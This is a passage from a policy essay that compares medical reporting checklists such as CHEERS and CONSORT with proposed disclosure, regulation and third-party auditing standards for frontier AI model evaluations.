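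A larger limitation is that changing only who funds evaluators would leave developers in control of access. METR took no money from developers and still made concessions to keep their cooperation. Rotation also has a drawback, because an evaluator who has spent months inside a company knows where to look, and a replacement has to start again. Koivula and Tlaie accept that funding alone is not enough, and they also want guaranteed access for assessors, a protected channel for reporting interference, and sanctions for companies that retaliate. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026) proposes a body that would accredit evaluators as well as fund them.

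### A draft item

Disclosure cannot remove these pressures, but it can tell readers which ones were present. An item for AI evaluations would have to cover more than item 27 and be specific enough that "the authors are independent" does not satisfy it. It also has to allow for confidentiality. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of sensitivity, and the categories it covers include funding and relationships with AI companies. The item could read:

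Evaluators should state who paid for the work, how much or on what basis, and whether they received free computing or other support. They should name their major donors and any known stakes those donors have in the developer or its competitors. They should describe their access to the AI model and to internal information, the dates, and the staff time available. They should say who chose the question, tests and main settings, and which results would benefit the developer, the funder and themselves. They should also state who could review, change, redact or block the report, whether anyone did so, and whether the conclusions depend on what readers cannot see. They should list any planned or completed tests whose results they have not published, and explain why. For everyone who worked on the evaluation, they should disclose any employment, consulting, equity or close personal ties involving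 the developer or its competitors in the past 36 months, and any current job talks. They should also list their organisation's earlier projects with the developer and any under negotiation. They should write "none" where there is nothing to disclose and "confidential" where an agreement prevents disclosure.

A recent evaluation is a hard case for this item. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic was improving its AI models on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier rate. METR would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), which also summarises the terms of the work. The evaluator whose job talks Bak-Coleman criticised took part in the assessment.

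| Part of the item | What the evaluators could write |
|---|---|
| Money | No payment from Anthropic; free tokens, used mostly for data analysis; METR's general funding comes mainly from donations |
| Access | About 15 interviews with staff; internal data on benchmarks, computing, headcount and AI use; a private version of the Risk Report |
| Time allowed | 12 August to 29 October 2026, with the equivalent of about 2.5 full-time staff |
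| Choice of tests | The main measure was Anthropic's own version of a public capabilities index; METR's alternative analyses gave 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier rate |
| Who gains | A low figure would support Anthropic's public statement in August; a high one would support its chief executive's case for slowing down and might attract investors |
| Review rights | Anthropic could redact any non-public information; METR could disclose that it had done so and whether findings depended on it |
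| Unpublished results | Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative; METR listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss |
| Staff interests | One evaluator was in talks with Anthropic about a job |
| Other projects | Several earlier reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, a test of its internal monitoring, and continuing employee-like access |

A statement that covered only the first row would make the evaluation look almost free of conflicts. The rows on redactions and staff interests are more informative together. Anthropic said it removed the evidence to protect information that could help competitors, which may well be true, but readers cannot check the estimate of "about twice". They have to trust the evaluators' judgement, so it matters more than usual that one evaluator might soon have gone to work for Anthropic.

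## Do reporting checklists work, and who would enforce one for AI?

The draft items for AI evaluations would help readers only if evaluators filled them in properly. Health economists have had CHEERS since 2013, and researchers have studied how they use it and what they still leave out.

### How health economists use CHEERS

*Reporting guidelines of health research studies are frequently used inappropriately* (Caulley, Catalá-López and colleagues, 2020) examined 50 economic evaluations that cited the 2013 checklist. In 21 (42%, with a 95% interval of 28% to 56%), their authors used it as intended, to decide what to report. Thirteen used it inappropriately, and 16 were unclear or fitted neither category. The rate of appropriate use was 64% for CONSORT but only 22% for PRISMA, the checklist for systematic reviews.

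The CHEERS task force (Husereau and colleagues) makes two small errors in describing this study. It says the study used a convenience sample, but Caulley and colleagues drew the articles at random. It also says that inappropriate use of CHEERS has increased over time, but Caulley and colleagues reported an increase in unclear or other uses.

Most authors who misused a guideline treated it as instructions for designing or carrying out research. This can be harmless, as when an AI evaluator keeps better records by starting to log token limits because a checklist asks for them. But a health economist who thinks a completed checklist makes a study sound may not notice that its key figure is one doctor's guess.

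*Transparency, openness, and reproducible research practices are frequently underused* (Catalá-López, Ridao and colleagues, 2023) reviews a random sample of 200 health economic evaluations from 2019. Of these, 88% disclosed the funding source and 96% reported a sensitivity analysis, but only 56% gave the data needed to recreate the main ICER. Only 3% gave enough data to recreate every ICER, including those from the sensitivity analyses, so readers could rarely check how other assumptions changed the results.

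Authors who cited a guideline reported the data for the main incremental cost-effectiveness ratio more often than those who did not (66% versus 44%). A checklist might likewise lead AI evaluators to report their inputs, but the difference may arise partly because careful authors are more likely to cite a guideline.

Researchers have since applied CHEERS 2022 to studies on particular topics, including many studies published before the checklist. *Methodological drivers, reporting completeness, and transferability in HPV vaccination economic evaluations* covers 33 evaluations of a vaccine that prevents cervical cancer. Average completeness rose from 72% in 2004–2010 to 77% in 2011–2017 and 82% in 2018–2025. Reporting was improving before CHEERS 2022, and without a comparison group nobody can tell how much either version of the checklist contributed. Authors reported assumptions and methods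 for handling uncertainty less consistently than basic items such as the time horizon.

Industry-funded studies in that review were less complete than the others (73% against 81%). In the much larger registry that Xie and Zhou used, sponsored studies had more of the high quality scores, so sponsored studies don't consistently report less.

Reporting of uncertainty and funding varies widely between topics. *The costs, health and economic impact of air pollution control strategies* covers at least 100 studies. Of these, 44 described how they examined uncertainty, 41 reported its effect on the results, 59 disclosed their funding source and 42 disclosed their competing interests. In *Economic Evaluation of Screening Strategy for Latent Tuberculosis Infection (LTBI)*, six of 11 studies did not report a funding source. All seven evaluations in *Cost-Effectiveness Analyses of Digital Health Technology*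 met the funding item, but fewer than half met the one on conflicts of interest. Item 27 also covers the funder's role, which is harder to report than the funder's name.

### Evidence from other checklists

The evidence on CONSORT is more extensive. *Does use of the CONSORT Statement impact the completeness of reporting* (Turner, Shamseer and colleagues, 2012) combined 50 evaluations covering 16,604 randomised trials. It compared journals that endorsed CONSORT with journals that did not, using 27 measures of completeness. Endorsing journals did better on 25, but only five differences were statistically significant. For example, their papers were 81% more likely to explain properly how the researchers concealed which treatment the next patient would receive.

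None of the 50 evaluations was a randomised experiment, so any better reporting in journals that endorse CONSORT may be due to those journals attracting better papers or having stricter editors. Journals counted as endorsers even if they only recommended the checklist in their instructions to authors. Three of the five authors disclosed that they had led the development of CONSORT.

Other guidelines have a weaker record. *Endorsements of five reporting guidelines for biomedical research by journals* describes a systematic review of nine guidelines that reached no firm conclusion about the effect of endorsement. *ARRIVE has not ARRIVEd* reports that five years after the ARRIVE guideline for animal research was introduced, papers in journals that supported it fully reported no more checklist items than papers in other journals.

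Randomised trials have tested more active methods. In one, a journal asked authors for a completed checklist (Hair, Macleod and colleagues, 2019, *A randomised controlled trial of an Intervention to Improve Compliance*). Another sent reminders to reviewers (Speich, Mann and colleagues, 2023, *Reminding Peer Reviewers of Reporting Guideline Items to Improve Completeness*). A third gave authors a template to write in (Struthers, Harwood and colleagues, 2025, *There is no reliable evidence that providing authors with customized article templates*). In a fourth, an expert checked each manuscript (Blanco, Schroter and colleagues, 2020, *Effect of an editorial intervention to improve the completeness of reporting*).

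| Trial | Method | Papers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hair and colleagues | Request for a completed ARRIVE checklist | 1,689 submitted | No paper in either group met every item; one of 38 subitems improved |
| Speich and colleagues | Email reminding reviewers of ten important items | 421 published, in two trials | 69% of items reported with the email and 67% without it; in the second trial, 46% in both groups |
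| Struthers and colleagues | Writing template based on the relevant checklist | 37 returned | 57% of items fully reported with the template, 50% without it (not significant) |
| Blanco and colleagues | Expert check of eight items, with specific requests to authors | 24 submitted | 7.0 of 8 items reported with the check, 5.7 without it |

Nobody at the journal in the first trial compared the completed checklists with the manuscripts, so authors could fill in the form without changing the paper. Hair and colleagues cite more encouraging results from ten *Nature* journals, where reporting improved after editors made a different checklist mandatory for revised papers.

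Only 37 of the 130 authors who joined the study by Struthers and colleagues sent in a manuscript. The interval for the template's effect runs from −5 to 18 percentage points, so a template might still be useful.

In Blanco and colleagues' trial, an expert told authors exactly what was missing from their manuscripts. For example, if a paper described a trial only as "double-blind", the expert asked who did not know which treatment the patients were getting. After adjustment for how complete the manuscripts were at the start, the check added 1.43 items (interval 0.31 to 2.58). It took an average of 87 minutes per manuscript. The trial was very small, and the researchers had to estimate final scores for six papers that the journal rejected. But the expert check is the only one of these methods with a clear benefit, and the only one in which someone checked the text and followed up.

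Machine learning conferences are a closer comparison, since the researchers who publish there also test AI models. In 2019, NeurIPS, one of the largest, introduced a reproducibility checklist and a policy encouraging authors to release their code. The share of accepted papers with code rose from about half to nearly three-quarters in a year, according to *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (Pineau et al., 2021). The code policy probably accounts for much of the increase.

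*Reproducibility in NLP* (Magnusson, Smith and Dodge, 2023) analysed 10,405 checklist responses from language technology conferences. After the conferences introduced the checklist, authors reported more about their settings and summary statistics. Papers with more "yes" answers were also more likely to be accepted. They may have been better papers, but the link also gives authors a reason to answer "yes" when unsure.

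### Better reports and better studies

All of these researchers measured how complete the reports were, not whether the findings were right. The medical trials were already over when Blanco and colleagues' expert saw the manuscripts, so the authors could add a missing detail but could not repair a weak design. Better reporting can also coexist with a large bias, as it did in the sponsored studies that Xie and Zhou examined.

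A reviewer who wants to judge both reporting and methods needs two tools. For example, *Fall Prevention Using the Fall TIPS Toolkit and Video‐Based Monitoring* used CHEERS only to mark each item as reported or not reported, and assessed the methods of the one full economic evaluation with a separate checklist made for that purpose.

AI evaluators have an advantage because they can often repeat a test within days. If a reviewer asks for the model's score without safeguards and the developer has never measured it, the developer can run the test before release. The request for better reporting would then also produce a better evaluation. The trials of medical papers could not test this, so it is only a plausible benefit.

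### Should anyone add up the score?

The CHEERS task force discourages total scores, but reviewers often calculate them anyway. *Economic evidence of alternative formulations and routes of administration* gives each item 1, 0.5 or 0 points, the same scale as STREAM, and rates 30 of 38 studies as good or excellent. The review of digital health technology rates five of seven evaluations as "very good", although most of the seven did not meet the item on conflicts of interest.

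A total score hides such gaps because every item counts equally. A study that omits funding and conflicts of interest can still meet 26 of the 28 items, or 93%. *Cost-effectiveness of the combination of immunotherapy and chemotherapy* reviewed 16 lung cancer studies. All of them met between 82% and 93% of the items and were classed as well reported, yet funding and conflicts of interest were among the items they most often missed.

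The total also depends on how a reviewer scores partial answers. Struthers and colleagues found that manuscripts written with the template fully reported 57% of the items. The figure rose to 75% when they counted partly reported items as complete, and would be 66% if those items earned half points. A developer could use any of these three methods to calculate its completeness score.

STREAM's scoring carries the same risks. A developer short of time can collect easy points by stating the number of questions, their format and the version of the AI model. It loses no more points for omitting the elicitation details than for omitting the number of questions, but in the invented laboratory test, a missing line about tools could reverse the reader's conclusion. If companies started to compete on their total scores, they would have little reason to report the difficult items first.

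Refusing to score reports also has drawbacks. Without numbers, a company can announce that it "follows STREAM" while leaving out half of the criteria, and few readers will check. Researchers also need some kind of count to tell whether reporting is improving. The near-zero average that Staufer and colleagues gave to the integrity of AI audits was useful because it made a gap obvious.

Narrow criteria like those of McCaslin and colleagues may help graders agree, but a total score would still need to be validated. Someone would have to show that a higher total means something, for example that outsiders who rerun the tests in high-scoring reports get results closer to the published ones. Until then, it is safest to publish the grade for each criterion without adding them up. Researchers can still track the share of model reports that meet each criterion. An organisation that needs a pass mark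 could require reports to cover a few essential items, such as elicitation and any right the developer had to change the report, instead of setting a minimum total.

### Who enforces reporting in health care

Journal editors are the first people who can enforce a checklist. CHEERS 2022 appeared in 15 journals at once, compared with ten for the 2013 version. But Catalá-López and colleagues note that some journals require a completed checklist, others only recommend one, and many do not mention guidelines at all. *BMJ Open* requires a CONSORT checklist for randomised trials, yet Blanco and colleagues noticed that its editors sometimes sent out papers without one. *Are reporting guidelines used in infectious diseases publications?* found that only about one in 15 articles from 2019 in five leading journals had used a guideline.

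Payers have more power than journal editors because many public and private insurers require a company to submit an economic evaluation before they will cover its treatment, and a refusal can cost the company a large part of its sales. Xie and Zhou point out that NICE in the UK and the Institute for Clinical and Economic Review in the US also use analyses by academic institutions. An academic group that can question the manufacturer's claim of a five-year benefit is a stronger check than an editor using a checklist. Many payers in poorer countries cannot afford such analyses and have to rely on published studies, so they depend most on good reporting.

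Model reports usually face neither an editor who can send them back nor a buyer who must accept the evidence before the product goes on sale. The developer writes the report, approves it and publishes it on its own website, often on the day it releases the AI model. McCaslin and colleagues add that several teams may contribute to a report under intense time pressure, which makes mistakes more likely even when nobody wants to hide anything.

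### What governments require

Three sets of public rules and one voluntary agreement partly fill this gap.

| Rules | Status in December 2026 | What they require on evaluations | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI | Voluntary way of complying with the binding AI Act | Detailed report to the EU's AI Office; public summary where necessary | Fines under the AI Act of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
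| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Public summary of risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Due to take effect in January 2027 | Similar to California's | Up to $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations |
| White House accord | Voluntary | Outside auditors by 31 December 2026 | None |

The EU Code is the closest to a reporting checklist. Before releasing an AI model that could pose a systemic risk, a company that has signed the Code must send the AI Office a report on the model. The report covers how the company ran and scored its evaluations, how it elicited the model's abilities, and how the results compare with human baselines where these exist. It also includes at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The public reports that Reed and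 colleagues graded had no examples.

Appendix 3 of the Code goes further than CHEERS because it covers how companies conduct evaluations as well as how they report them. It calls for valid and reproducible results. Elicitation has to be at least state of the art and match what people who misuse the AI model could realistically achieve. It also requires independent outside evaluators, except for AI models similar to ones already shown to be safe and for companies that cannot find anyone qualified.

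The AI Office can therefore act like a payer's academic reviewers if it has enough expert staff to read the reports closely. Outsiders cannot easily check whether it does, because companies need to publish only a summary, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. Companies can also remove commercially sensitive details.

California's law gives the public a stronger right to information but requires less detail. A large developer could probably satisfy it by summarising the invented laboratory test as "54%, below our threshold of 60%" and adding that an outside evaluator ran it. The law does not require developers to report the token limit, an interval or results under other assumptions. It does forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which could make developers more careful about claiming that a capability is absent.

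SB 53 could also make a checklist enforceable. Large developers have to publish a safety framework and can be fined for breaking it. If a company's framework said that every model report would meet certain STREAM criteria, the state's attorney general could act when a report did not. But the risk of being fined may lead companies to commit to less in their frameworks. New York's law takes the same approach and adds an oversight office within the state's financial regulator.

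Under the White House accord, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026). Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later, so the companies must choose auditors before they know the standards. Neither deadline is for a public report. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three proposals in Congress that would let the government block dangerous AI models, but none is law.

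### Auditors need a reporting format too

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) makes the most detailed case for auditors. It argues that transparency alone cannot give outsiders well-founded trust in the leading AI companies. Many of the relevant details are confidential for good reasons and take expertise to interpret. Public information also rarely shows the precise conditions of a test, whether its conclusions apply more widely, or whether the company softened or withheld bad findings.

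Readers of a report with all the draft items would learn the conditions of the test and some of the limits on its conclusions. They could not tell whether the developer had described these honestly or listed every test, but an auditor with access to the company's records could check both.

Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to look beyond individual AI models and examine a company's information security, its internal use of AI and how it makes safety decisions. Even a flawless report on the laboratory test would offer little reassurance if a criminal group could steal the model and remove its safeguards.

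They propose four levels of assurance. The first matches current best practice, and they recommend it as a baseline for all frontier AI. The second, a near-term goal for the most advanced companies, gives auditors more non-public information so that auditors rely less on the company's own statements. The third and fourth levels are not yet feasible. At the fourth, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company.

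Several of the authors work for organisations that evaluate or audit AI companies, including METR and Apollo Research, and these organisations would gain from more demand for audits. Their argument still fits the evidence from medicine, where reporting clearly improved when an expert checked the manuscript but not when a journal only asked for a form. An auditor could make similarly specific requests and also check the answers against the logs.

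But people outside the company will see the auditor's report, not the logs. If the report says only that the company reached the second level and the auditor found no serious problems, readers are in the same position as an insurer who sees only "$40,000 per QALY". Brundage and colleagues accept that audit reports need a standard structure. They list scope, level of assurance, conclusions, reasoning and recommendations, and would let companies publish a redacted version. But an auditor could fill in all five sections without giving a token limit, an interval or any alternative test results. The input table and the other draft items would make the "reasoning" section specific enough to check.

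A table of inputs would also help with another of their proposals, that an audit finding should lapse when its main assumptions no longer hold. If the developer in the invented example later offered customers 200,000 tokens per answer, anyone with the table could see that the earlier finding had lapsed.

Brundage and colleagues worry that auditing could become a "checkbox exercise", as the checklist request did in Hair and colleagues' trial. They suggest a body to oversee the auditors, modelled on the one that supervises company auditors in the US, with the power to withdraw accreditation. This body could require a common reporting format and check a sample of reports against the evidence. They also want governments to require audits when buying AI for sensitive uses such as health and defence. A government buyer could then refuse a product with poor evidence, as an insurer can refuse to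 cover a drug.

Checking the reports would take a modest amount of work. Blanco and colleagues' expert spent about 11 minutes on each item. At that rate, a test with 23 applicable STREAM criteria would take about four hours, and a model report with ten such tests would take roughly one working week. Confidential evidence and unfamiliar methods could easily double that. The auditor would have to finish early enough before release for the developer to answer questions and rerun a test.
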